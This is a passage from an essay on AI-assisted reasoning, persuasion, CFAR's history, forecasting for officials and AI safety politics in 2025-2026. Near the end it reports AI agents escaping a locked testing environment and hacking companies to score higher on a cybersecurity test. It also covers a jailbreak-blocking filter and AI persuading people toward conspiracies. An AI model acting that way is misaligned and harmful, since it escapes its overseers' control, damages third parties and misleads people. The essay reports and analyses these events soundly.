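The 56% preference for the AI is narrow, but the AI could serve thousands of groups at once, while a human mediator can serve only one. This could make it much cheaper to offer the public the weekends of discussion described in the previous section. The system doesn't check facts, though, so it can help a group agree on something false. For AI policy, it would be most useful where people already accept the same evidence but disagree about what to do.

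### When the help stops

The clearest evidence that a tool can improve people's answers without improving their skills comes from students. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment in Turkey that randomly assigned secondary-school classes, with nearly 1,000 pupils in total, to practise mathematics with or without AI. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than pupils without one, but many of them had asked it for the answers. When everyone then took an exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had it.

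Another group used a version that gave hints based on teachers' advice and withheld the answer. These pupils scored 127% higher than the control group in practice. In the exam, without the tutor, they scored about the same as the control group, so this design prevented the harm but produced no measurable gain.

Adults may also lose skills they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors in Poland who had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The share of examinations without AI in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in the doctors' patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

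A randomised experiment supports the same worry. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of tools. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Among those with the assistant, programmers who asked it to explain things did better than those who just let it write the program.

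A doctor with a good AI may still find more growths than she did alone. But an organisation can't expect people to learn from a tool and then manage without it. Forethought is concerned about this kind of dependency because people who have stopped reasoning critically are less likely to notice when a tool misleads them.

### The same ability can spread false claims

If an eight-minute conversation can talk someone out of a false belief, it might also be able to talk someone into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). People discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards was about as good at raising belief as at lowering it, and the standard version produced similar results. The AI was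 far less able to promote the theory when instructed to use only accurate information, and a second, honest conversation reversed the increase in belief.

Truth therefore gives an AI some advantage only if someone insists that the AI be truthful, and people who want to win may not. In an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that the training methods and instructions that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. The most persuasive models made the largest number of factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong.

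By June 2026, AI was better at persuasion than people who do it for a living. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A health ministry could use this ability to explain vaccines, but an AI company could also use it to convince the public that its new model is safe, and the company would probably have more money and a better model to do the persuading.

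Advocates of epistemic tools can reply that this makes the tools more urgent. Persuasive AI will arrive whether or not anyone builds a good fact-checker, and people will be better off facing it with some help than with none. That is a good reason to build tools that check claims and show their sources, but a much weaker reason to build AI that argues better for the truth, since other people can use most of the same techniques to argue for anything.

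### Getting people to use a good tool

X could show AI notes to millions of people because it owned the platform they were already using. But before ministers or company boards can use an AI tool, somebody has to buy it, check that it is secure, and persuade busy people to change how they work.

From 2010 to 2020, American intelligence agencies ran a prediction market in which their own staff traded forecasts on classified questions. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022), which draws on interviews with officials, found that producing forecasts was less of a difficulty than getting an established bureaucracy to want them. If ten years weren't enough to win officials over to a working market, three years is a tight schedule for an AI system they have more reason to distrust.

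Political distrust could slow adoption even if a tool is fair. One participant in the discussion on Forethought's newsletter expected half of the public to see any model as left-wing and the other half as right-wing, and wanted a separate model with completely public training data. Building one nearly as good as the leading models would be very expensive. Community Notes has a cheaper solution: it lets anyone's AI write notes but shows only those that people with opposing views approve. That works for short corrections that thousands of people can rate. Confidential forecasts for a government can't be rated this way, so trust in them would have to come from a record of accuracy, which takes time to build.

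Forethought recommends getting early versions of these tools into use before they are very good, so that people become familiar with them and developers learn what goes wrong. This is in tension with its fear that people will come to trust the wrong tool first. Forethought replies that some tool will come first anyway, and that people who worry about this would do harm by leaving the field to those who don't. The reply is convincing if the deadline is short, because the tools officials are using in 2027 matter a great deal if there is no time to replace them, and there may not be.

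### What a short deadline requires

When time is short, AI tools mainly need to help people reach better answers while they are using them. A minister who has to decide in March whether to let a company release a model needs a good judgement by then, even if she couldn't have reached it alone or won't still reason well in 2030. The experiments show that AI can provide this kind of help, often from the first session. Using AI to improve people's own reasoning has had much worse results, but most people can do without that improvement on a short timeline.

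Most people can rely on AI tools to help them reason, but some will need to reason well without them, because some decisions will come when the tools are off or when nobody should rely on them. A company that suspects its AI of deceiving it can't find out by asking the same AI. If officials respond to a serious incident by shutting down AI systems, they will lose their assistants when they most need to think clearly. If skill can fade within four weeks, as it seemed to in the experiment with news items, even a one-year deadline leaves plenty of time for people to become dependent.

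Someone also has to know when to overrule the tool, which is hard when the tool is usually right. Suppose an official uses a tool that answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If she always follows it, she will be right 90% of the time. If she overrules half of its wrong answers, she gains 5 percentage points, but if she also overrules a tenth of its right answers, she loses 9 and ends up at 86%. To do better than always following the tool, she must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If the tool were right only 60% of the time, she would need to be just over one and a half times as likely.

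On questions where the tool has a clear track record, such as short-term forecasts, she should therefore usually follow its answer, and defer to it more as it improves. Her own reasoning is most valuable on questions where nobody has been able to measure the tool's accuracy, which include many of the biggest questions about AI. She needs to practice reasoning about these without the tool before she has to decide.

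## Is it better to train a few people than the public?

A workshop for a hundred people can do more about AI than a short video that reaches a million, if the hundred have enough influence. Suppose the workshop improves each person's judgement ten times as much as the video does. The workshop then does more only if its average participant has more than a thousand times as much influence on AI as the average viewer. The head of an AI company easily has that much, but a student who hopes to work on AI one day probably doesn't yet.

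The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) spent years training a small number of people, partly in the hope of helping with AI. According to CFAR (2025), it was active from 2012 to 2020 and then went quiet until the middle of 2025. Its 2015 study of its participants hardly measured reasoning.

### From anyone curious to people working on AI

Anna Salamon, CFAR's co-founder and executive director, began working on the risk from AI in 2008. She estimates in *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025) that perhaps twenty people were working on it then, the equivalent of about five full-time jobs. A CFAR workshop takes about 25 guests, so one long weekend could have reached everyone in the field. Five full-time recruits would have doubled the hours worked.

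CFAR's early workshops were open to people with varied interests. They taught techniques such as "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for a claim that both their opinions depend on. In 2016 CFAR announced that it would focus on the fairly small groups of people working on existential risk, especially risk from AI. It thought that AI safety was limited more by how well people reasoned, alone and together, than by how many people supported it.

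Suppose a thousand people agree that AI is dangerous but can't tell a promising safety technique from a useless one. Teaching them to tell the difference could redirect all their work, while persuading another thousand people that AI is dangerous would achieve little.

CFAR decided to look for people who would contribute more to AI safety if they reasoned better, and whom it was able to teach. It kept its public workshops and expected to put about as much work into developing them as before. This was partly because people with other interests add to the art of reasoning and help keep it honest, and partly because CFAR needed the income.

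On LessWrong, where CFAR made the announcement, someone doubted that people who know enough about AI to affect its safety would lack rationality. Another reader answered with a story about Daniel Kahneman, who helped discover the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. Kahneman once led a team writing a school textbook on judgement and decision-making, which its members guessed would take about two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done, and learned that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

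The story shows that experts can need help, but it also casts doubt on whether a course can provide it. Kahneman fell for the planning fallacy while writing a textbook about such errors, so four days of lessons may not protect an AI researcher. A third reader replied that knowing about an error might make people less prone to it without making them immune. That is reasonable, and the trials of adult training support it, but CFAR had no comparable figures for its own workshops.

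Getting influential people to attend was also a problem. When someone asked who could affect AI safety, the suggestions included Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and the staff of DeepMind. The sceptic wondered how CFAR would sell them a course in rationality, since it couldn't easily tell them that they didn't know how to succeed. The participants in the 2015 study were 27 on average. If they are influential now, at about 38, the benefit took as long to arrive as it does with many school programmes.

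### Can a school of reasoning have a favourite conclusion?

The most serious objection came from a lawyer who had attended one of CFAR's first courses in 2011 and now expected to stop donating. He argued that CFAR's staff would spend nearly all their time with people who considered AI the most important problem, and would be tempted to discover, promote and discuss only methods of reasoning that led to the same view. Students would learn the best of the methods that favour work on AI, which might not be the best methods overall.

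A curriculum could become biased without anyone being dishonest. A school might try two exercises, one in which students multiply small probabilities by enormous stakes, and another in which they check how often past predictions of disaster came true. The first tends to make people more worried about AI, and the second less. Teachers who think the worry is obviously justified will feel that the first exercise works and that the second confuses people. If they keep dropping exercises that don't seem to work, after a few years the curriculum will be biased, and they will sincerely believe they tested it.

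The lawyer also pointed out that nobody can easily check whether work on AI risk is succeeding. Anyone can look up the average global temperature, and a campaign against nuclear weapons has clearly failed if it hasn't removed any warheads in ten years. But only experts can judge progress on AI safety, and if CFAR trained them, few might be willing to accuse it of failure. He didn't object to special seminars for AI researchers, but he opposed increasing them from roughly half of CFAR's effort to all of it, because he thought the last few seminars would do less for AI safety than the ideas CFAR would lose by no longer meeting other kinds of people.

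CFAR replied that its staff had opinions about AI and that hiding them would be worse. It also promised to give people who disagreed all the information they would want, even information CFAR considered misleading. This demanding standard would protect visitors from being misled in an argument. It does less to prevent bias in the choice of exercises and guests, which the staff might not notice. The lawyer had already said that he appreciated CFAR's openness but didn't think it would be enough.

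CFAR's defenders argued instead that members of a group can make plans that rely on one another if they all know the others are committed to AI safety, and that this is harder in an officially neutral group. One defender credited CFAR with helping the Future of Life Institute. The Institute's leaders had attended CFAR workshops, and it drew many volunteers from CFAR's circle. It held a conference on AI, after which Elon Musk pledged $10 million for safety research. If CFAR made the pledge possible, a few workshops achieved a lot. But the pledge is poor evidence that they improved anyone's reasoning, since a good club that taught nothing might have achieved the same.

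Openly choosing a cause also changed who would come. One participant doubted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) ideas about AI and had been willing to attend partly because CFAR seemed separate from it. Another donor stopped giving and offered to give a neutral school more than they had ever given CFAR. People like these were the most likely to notice a bias towards AI.

### What Salamon thinks went wrong

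Nine years later, CFAR reported about 1,900 attendances at its programmes of four and a half days or more, counting some people more than once. From 2012 to 2020, most of its donations came from people worried about AI. They gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI and, to a lesser extent, for other safety work, or because they expected it to help with AI in some other way.

The reason CFAR gave in 2016 was that good reasoning mattered more than the number of supporters, yet many of its donors were paying for recruits. A donor can count recruits after a year but can't see whether anyone's judgement has improved. An organisation that depends on such donors will be under pressure to produce recruits, even if it believes reasoning matters more.

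Salamon writes that she was frightened about AI all the time. At workshops she paid most attention to guests who were good at mathematics or programming and thought somewhat like MIRI, and to those who might donate or organise. She was too tired to take much interest in people whose skills or ways of doing research were unfamiliar to her. She believes that she and other leaders passed these preferences on to former participants, and that this made the whole community narrower.

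She also found criticism hard to bear, because she thought many of the staff would lose heart if even a few people said in public that CFAR was doing things wrong. When someone suggested a better plan, she felt she had to adopt it, refute it, or arrange for such people to know less about CFAR's workings next time. Jack Carroll, an instructor, felt obliged to represent CFAR and its skills, and used to hide as much as possible when classes weren't in session.

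The lawyer was therefore at least partly right. The organisation taught people to welcome evidence against their beliefs, but it was sometimes tempted to prevent such evidence from arising. But Salamon describes the whole period from 2012 to 2020, so the 2016 decision can't have caused all of this. It may have mostly made an existing priority public. She also doesn't say that the techniques were biased towards AI, which was the lawyer's main fear, and the revived workshops still use about two thirds of the old material.

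Her account is also one person's memory, and she published it while raising money for a new version of CFAR that she believes has fixed these faults. That gives her a reason to make the old version look worse. Still, few directors tell potential donors how they used to avoid criticism, so her willingness to do so gives the account some credibility.

### What to give up in an emergency

Salamon had questioned this way of working before, in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022), where she asked what people should sacrifice if AI is an emergency. Her answer depended on how soon the danger will come and how well people know what to do about it.

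The first condition is easy to put into numbers. Suppose someone does 50% more work than usual for a year, burns out, and does half as much as usual for the next two years. If the deadline comes after one year, she has done 1.5 years' worth of work instead of 1. After two years she has done 2, the same as if she had worked normally, and after three years she has done 2.5 instead of 3. The sacrifice pays only if the deadline is less than two years away. (CFAR's staff often worked more than 60 hours a week, for a danger that was still ahead when the workshops stopped in 2020.)

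The second condition is that the extra work achieves something. Someone working overtime to pay the mortgage and keep her home knows exactly what it is for. Salamon saw people exhaust themselves in more or less random machine-learning internships because of AI, and doubted that they knew how the work would help. She argued that people who don't know which task will help should avoid sacrificing their general abilities for one task, even if time is short.

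She wouldn't have been surprised if the greatest danger came within a couple of years, or after more than thirty. Her conclusion relied less on dates than on her belief that nobody had a good plan for making AI safe. She suspected that many people wearing themselves out on a particular approach could contribute at least as much, even within five years, by building general abilities. These included trusting each other's word, telling the truth under pressure, finishing projects together, and knowing science and engineering deeply. She also wanted people to do the obvious safety research wherever they could without burning out.

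Most arguments for general improvement get much weaker when timelines are short, but the argument for training people who already work on AI doesn't depend on having decades. They don't first have to reach adulthood or win office. The argument's weak point is the claim that good plans are lacking. People can know that a reliable test for deception would be useful without knowing how to make a superintelligence safe. The case for setting other things aside to finish such tasks gets stronger as more of them become clear.

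One reader added that emergencies can be attractive because they seem to leave only one option and so spare people difficult choices. Claims of an emergency also spread easily because they persuade others to drop what they are doing and help. Both are reasons to check the predicted date and the plan before giving anything up.

### The second attempt

CFAR ran a full workshop again in November 2025. Its instructors now work part-time, and about a third of the material is new. The new part encourages participants to trust their own judgement and try small experiments, rather than adopt habits because an instructor recommends them. Salamon compares this to chess, where a player learns much more by making the moves that seem good to her, and finding out what is wrong with her thinking when she loses, than by following a friend's advice. Salamon also worries that people who practise deferring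 to teachers about their own minds, on a vague promise that it will help with AI, might later defer to the leader of a cult.

CFAR says it no longer derives its work from any goal concerning AI, such as recruiting researchers or persuading people to support better policies. Salamon says her own motives relate to AI safety in some respects and not in others. She hopes that people who feel responsible for the results of their actions will be less inclined to help AI companies, but she calls this only a hope.

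CFAR has also stopped trying to improve the general public's reasoning. Its earlier efforts contributed to university courses and produced a book by Julia Galef, another of its founders. So the new CFAR follows neither of the strategies compared in this section. Someone who donates to it because of AI is counting on a benefit that CFAR doesn't promise.

Some people who know CFAR well don't want it back. Duncan Sabien worked there from 2015 to 2019, directed the curriculum for much of that time and wrote the handbook. He spoke out strongly against CFAR after it announced new workshops. Salamon reports this in her appeal for donations but doesn't give his reasons. Several old friends and former colleagues told her more quietly that they weren't sure bringing CFAR back was a good idea. Most of the people she heard from were pleased, including two former instructors who said so publicly. But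 this is weak evidence of wider support, because people who left unhappy are less likely to be in touch with her.

CFAR planned about four workshops for 2026 and expected to lose roughly $130,600 on them. It later reported on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, that donations had fallen short, and mentioned only two workshops, in January and September. At two workshops of 25 people a year, CFAR would need 38 years to match its earlier attendance. Workshops on this scale are enough to test new lessons on volunteers. But with transformative AI possibly a few years away, they would train too few people to make much difference unless some of those people hold unusual power.

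### A forum, a venue and a website

Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, concentrates its effort on a small community without teaching anyone a course. It runs LessWrong and a conference venue called Lighthaven. Salamon thinks that it has mostly taken over CFAR's old job of spreading useful concepts and helping newcomers fit in, and that it does the job superbly. (She is hardly neutral, since she donates to it.)

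A forum has one clear advantage over a school, which is that its readers can easily find both sides of a dispute. The lawyer made his case against CFAR on the same site where CFAR had announced its decision, and any donor could read both. At a workshop, the guests hear mainly from the staff, and former guests with doubts aren't there to share them. But people who find a forum's usual opinions ridiculous tend to leave, and those who stay may take the lack of objections for agreement.

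Lightcone also built the website for *AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues. This was quicker than training people, and it reached people whom no workshop had. Vice-President JD Vance said he had read the scenario in a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. One reader in his position may matter more than most of the people who attended CFAR.

Lightcone's contribution is harder to determine. Kokotajlo was already well known, and people would have read the scenario on a plain page too, though probably fewer of them. Nobody has measured how many more people read it because of Lightcone's work, and reading a forecast doesn't necessarily teach people how to judge one.

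Lightcone claims to have played a substantial part in how the world is dealing with the development of AI smarter than humans. It thinks the effect has probably been good, but admits that such things are exceptionally hard to know. It made this claim while asking for donations. A large effect on public debate could also be harmful. If the scenario persuaded some people to slow AI down and others to race, the number of readers doesn't show which group was larger.

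### Better advice for officials

It may be faster to give officials good judgements than to train them to reason. A minister is unlikely to spend four days at a workshop, but she could get an answer from a team of proven forecasters within a week. In the tournament described earlier, teams of the best forecasters had less than half the error score of untrained people working alone. They were selected for ability, which makes the result weaker evidence that training works, but that doesn't matter to a minister who only wants the best available forecast.

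Forecasting also partly answers the lawyer's complaint that nobody can check work on AI risk. A team can predict whether a company will delay its next model, or whether a new model will pass a certain test, and learn within months whether it was right. Nobody can score a forecast about the next century in time to use it, but someone who is often wrong about the coming year deserves less trust about the coming decade.

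Governments have tried this. The American intelligence agencies' prediction market, described earlier, struggled to gain support within the bureaucracy. In 2020, the British government started Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting platform for its own officials. These projects show that officials will make forecasts, but not that ministers decide differently because of them.

A forecast changes an official's decision only if she asks for it, learns something she didn't already believe, and acts on it. Suppose she asks for forecasts on 20% of her important decisions, 30% of those forecasts surprise her, and she acts on 30% of the surprises. The forecasts then change 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 1.8%, of her important decisions. If she asked every time and the other two rates stayed the same, they would change 9%. Better forecasters can't help with decisions she doesn't ask them about. AI forecasting tools will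 be cheaper, but it will be just as hard to get officials to consult them.

An office could test whether the advice affects its decisions by writing down its plan before it sees the forecast and comparing the plan with what it then does. This would take almost no effort, and it would also reveal officials who ask for forecasts only to support decisions they have already made.

However, forecasters answer only the questions they are asked. An official who never thinks to ask whether an AI system could be hiding its abilities from its testers won't get a forecast about it. Someone in her office still needs to reason well enough to know what to ask.

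### Better thinkers, worse groups

Training a few people together can make each of them more accurate and their joint judgement worse. Suppose ten advisers each estimate the percentage chance that a new model will be dangerous, and the minister takes the average. Each adviser's typical error is 10 percentage points, and the errors have a correlation of 0.2, because the advisers read some of the same reports. The typical error of the average is

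10 × √[(1 + 9 × 0.2) ÷ 10] = 5.3 points

Now all ten attend the same workshop. It reduces each adviser's error by a tenth, to 9 points, but they come back with the same ideas and the same friends, and the correlation rises to 0.5. The typical error of the average becomes

9 × √[(1 + 9 × 0.5) ÷ 10] = 6.7 points

The minister is worse off even though every adviser has improved. The gain from the workshop disappears once the correlation between the advisers' errors rises above about 0.27. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much a reasoning course makes people's errors alike. A good course could even reduce the correlation if it taught people to form an opinion before hearing anyone else's. In the tournament, teams that discussed their forecasts did better than people working alone, so contact between forecasters needn't cause groupthink. But those teams were predicting events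 whose outcomes they would soon learn, while advisers who share a mistake about superintelligence might not find out in time.

This risk is larger when the trainees already resemble one another. Some researchers outside the AI safety community distrust it because it is insular. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI systems at Harvard's Kempner Institute, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. If this distrust keeps critics away, the community has more trouble noticing its own mistakes.

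The shortage of people has also eased. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, have risen roughly twentyfold in three years, and that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. CFAR should therefore be less useful as a recruiter than it was. Selection matters more, because a programme that accepts one applicant in twenty can fill every place with people who think like its staff more easily than one that accepts half.

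If transformative AI is a few years away, training a few people makes most sense when they already hold the relevant posts, come from different backgrounds, and will use the skill within months. CFAR mostly taught young people who had sought it out, many of whom already shared its interests, so its record counts more against choosing people that way than against training small groups in general. Forecasts for officials depend less on anyone's character and are easier to check.

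No controlled trial has compared the effects of any of these approaches on decisions about AI. Stories about successful participants can't replace one, because ambitious people who travel to California to think about AI might have worked on it anyway. Popular programmes could now run a trial at little expense by admitting their strongest applicants as usual and drawing lots among those who just about qualify, as CFAR did on a small scale in 2012. A year later, they could ask the winners and losers of the draw to forecast the same thirty events in AI, then compare the two groups' accuracy and how often the members of each made the same mistakes.

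## What can targeted action achieve in the time, and does it need a better-reasoning public?

Someone who wants AI to be safer by 2028 can develop a safety technique, help pass a law, or tell people that AI is dangerous, all without first teaching the public how to judge such claims. Each of these targeted approaches has produced some results since the start of 2025.

### A filter, a law and a bestseller

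Technical research can be quick. In January 2025, Anthropic described a filter made of AI models, meant to stop its chatbot from helping people to build weapons such as nerve agents. The company tried 10,000 prompts designed to trick the chatbot into breaking its rules, and the filter cut the share that worked from 86% to 4.4%. By May, less than four months later, Anthropic was using the technique to protect a model on public sale.

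Anthropic made these measurements itself, and when it invited the public to attack the filter that February, four people got past all eight challenges. The filter also addresses a danger that people already understood and could test for, whereas nobody can yet test a method for controlling a superintelligence by trying 10,000 attacks on one.

Laws take longer. In February 2024, the California senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill to make developers test their largest models for catastrophic risks, but the governor vetoed it in September. Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB 53, in January 2025, and the governor signed it that September. Since 1 January 2026, large developers have had to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. Counting the failed attempt, the law took nearly two years to take effect, and it mostly requires disclosure.

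Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, has moved from research to persuasion. At the start of 2024 it announced that policy would come first, communications second and research third, because it thought research very unlikely to make superintelligence safe in time. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international halt and became a *New York Times* bestseller. Its title names the error Yudkowsky wants to correct, whereas in 2009 he had imagined a teacher who cures people of an error without ever mentioning it. The book's sales don't show that it changed what any government does.

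Campaigners can also go straight to politicians. In Canada, one employee of the campaign group ControlAI brought together MPs from several parties who signed a public statement about superintelligence, and parliamentary hearings followed. In the United States, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. If the handful was five, the number doubled about every 14 months. At that pace, half of Congress would have discussed either subject by about mid-2029. Only about three of the 40 had introduced bills on either.

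### Is political will the bottleneck?

Some people who brief officials about AI think that safety now depends more on political will than on further research. Their main argument is that companies don't use the safety measures they already know. SaferAI, an organisation that rates how developers manage risk, gave the highest-scoring company 35%. A company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59%. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, says he used to think that safety required a deep insight. He now thinks that about 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the problem, but he has become much more pessimistic about how many companies will carry out.

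Greenblatt's estimates suggest how much is at stake. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world goes on trying roughly as hard as it does now, and about 19% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown and real enforcement. (An earlier version of the second figure was 7%, so neither deserves much trust.)

On this view, the main reason officials haven't acted is that most of them have never had a serious conversation about the danger. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, about 7% raised loss of control and fewer than 1% mentioned extinction or anything like it. By one 2025 estimate, American organisations working on AI policy employed the equivalent of about 200 full-time researchers and 56 advocates. Proponents want the numbers to be closer to equal. They also want several groups to take the same message to the same officials, because one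 meeting won't change a busy minister's priorities.

Many of them run organisations that do this kind of advocacy, so they too may be suspected of concluding that their favourite work is the most important. SaferAI's ratings also support research more than they might seem to. If copying every existing practice gets a company to 59%, the other 41 points must come from things no company does yet, some of which may not have been invented.

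Advocacy can also backfire. People worried about AI founded OpenAI, which then greatly sped up AI development. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who takes superintelligence fairly seriously, fears that governments in a hurry will lock in bad rules. Advocates reply that they now have specific requests to make, and that a poor rule is a small risk next to an AI takeover. This will convince anyone who puts the chance of a takeover at 50%, but not Ball, who thinks it is far less likely.

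### What does persuasion about AI achieve?

Public worry about AI can grow quickly. YouGov found that the share of Americans expecting AI to harm society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. In a separate poll that June, 43% said they were concerned that AI might cause human extinction. Yet when Gallup asked people to name the country's most important problem, only about 1% mentioned AI. A politician who reads these results will conclude that voters agree with the campaigners but won't vote against anyone for ignoring them.

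Polls also can't show who changed people's minds. During those six months, Americans read news about AI, used it at work and heard that it might take their jobs. Without a control group, campaigners can't tell how much of the 13-point change they caused.

Few controlled experiments have tested messages about AI risk, but research on other subjects suggests the effects would be modest. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman studied long doorstep conversations in which canvassers listen as well as talk. They found that these shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to the 53rd percentile. Brief contact from an election campaign has almost no effect on how people vote. The course in Bihar had four times the effect of the doorstep conversations, but it took six hours and the effect was on a different outcome. A 2025 report by the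 research group Seismic suggests that people come to worry about AI through things they already care about, such as jobs or mental health. If so, a campaign that opens with those concerns may work better than one that opens with extinction.

Online video is cheap enough for small effects to be worth having. *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025) estimates what donors get per dollar from YouTube channels about AI safety. It multiplies the minutes people watched by three factors: how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how closely that message matches what the donor wants people to hear. Good channels produced 150 to 300 of these adjusted minutes per dollar. Promoting existing videos through YouTube buys about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar, and paying people the average global wage to watch would buy about 10.

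The data were rough. One creator replied that his short videos should score 389 rather than 18, mainly because the estimate had his viewing figures wrong by a factor of ten. He also thought viewers watch far less of a podcast than the 33% Abramovitch and Chen had assumed. They stood by their figure for his costs but welcomed corrections to the data.

The three factors matter more than any of these corrections, and they are personal judgements. Abramovitch and Chen suggested that the American president alone might count for as much as a billion ordinary people. At 200 adjusted minutes per dollar, one minute of his attention would then be worth as much as $5 million spent on good videos. Even if that is right, the estimate doesn't measure whether viewing changes minds or leads to new laws. A donor can still use it to avoid paying ten times too much for the same audience.

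### What moved the companies and the White House in 2026?

Safety rules for aircraft and nuclear power mostly followed accidents. In mid-2026, advocates of building political will warned against waiting for a comparable AI accident. They argued that an incident changes people's minds only if they already believe such an event would signal danger, recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next. An incident that could test this argument occurred within weeks.

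On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it (Fortune, 2026). On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own agents. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

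A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". When the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described it, the letter had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist. Fortune (2026) wrote that the incident seemed to have caused widespread alarm inside and outside the companies. The signatories wanted governments involved because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less careful rivals.

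The incident may not have prompted the letter, though the timing makes it an obvious candidate. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the signatories mainly warned that companies may soon automate AI research completely and that AI could then improve too fast for people to oversee. They could have worried about that without any attack, and the organisers may have started drafting before July.

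The letter's wording helped too. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz credits its success to calling for the ability to slow AI down later instead of a slowdown now, avoiding words like "pause", and not spelling out the full danger. This is awkward for advocates who want everyone to talk openly about extinction, but the signatories had little need to have the danger explained because they build AI themselves.

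It isn't clear whether the staff influenced their bosses or the other way round. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed only after the letter was public. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* suggests that he may have held back to avoid pressuring employees, or that the organisers may have kept him out of it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, didn't sign at first, but he told a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development. He also said, according to Axios, that the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally".

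In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of agents pursuing a goal nobody had given them. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He didn't cite public opinion as a reason, though he argued that society must have a say.

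The incident probably hardened a view that Amodei was already forming. In January he still thought that laws requiring companies to be open about their safety practices were the right place to start (SiliconANGLE (2026)). By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was comparing political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a day to say hello. His own account of his motives is incomplete evidence, since his company was two months from selling shares to the public.

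Earlier campaigns are harder to assess. Amodei wrote that slowing down made little sense when campaigners proposed it in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about safety. So that campaign hadn't persuaded him, though it may have made the idea familiar to the employees who signed in 2026. The newer Team Human campaign, which demands an international agreement to slow AI down, came too late to have caused the letter or the essay, since *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported its launch in October.

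The White House also acted, but arguably in the opposite direction. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for government officials to examine the most advanced models before release. On 29 September, he and six companies signed a one-page accord under which the companies would set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that concern about safety and calls for regulation were both rising at the time, and that the president described the result as "self-policing". The accord isn't legally enforceable (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*) and has no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). The timing is consistent with pressure having produced the accord, but also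 with the accord having been a way to relieve that pressure without passing a law.

The accord has had some practical effect. On 3 December, US officials and the companies agreed that each company would hire an auditor and form its internal team by the end of the month, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The first standards would therefore come about six months after the attack, a much faster timeline than that of California's law, but a company that misses these deadlines breaks no law.

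The influence of ordinary voters is easiest to see in the November midterm elections. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, the elections showed that people were unhappy about AI, and the Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, seemed to be taking this seriously. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI that builds better AI. Voters may not have prompted his proposal, because many issues decide elections and he had called for a slowdown two months earlier. People also don't need to reason well about AI to be unhappy about it.

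Besides publishing an essay, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and began moving more than 100 people from improving its models to making them safer. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay (La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*). Smaller-scale research continued and will make up part of the lost time (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026)). Both Anthropic and OpenAI had also kept releasing advanced models after September (Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*).

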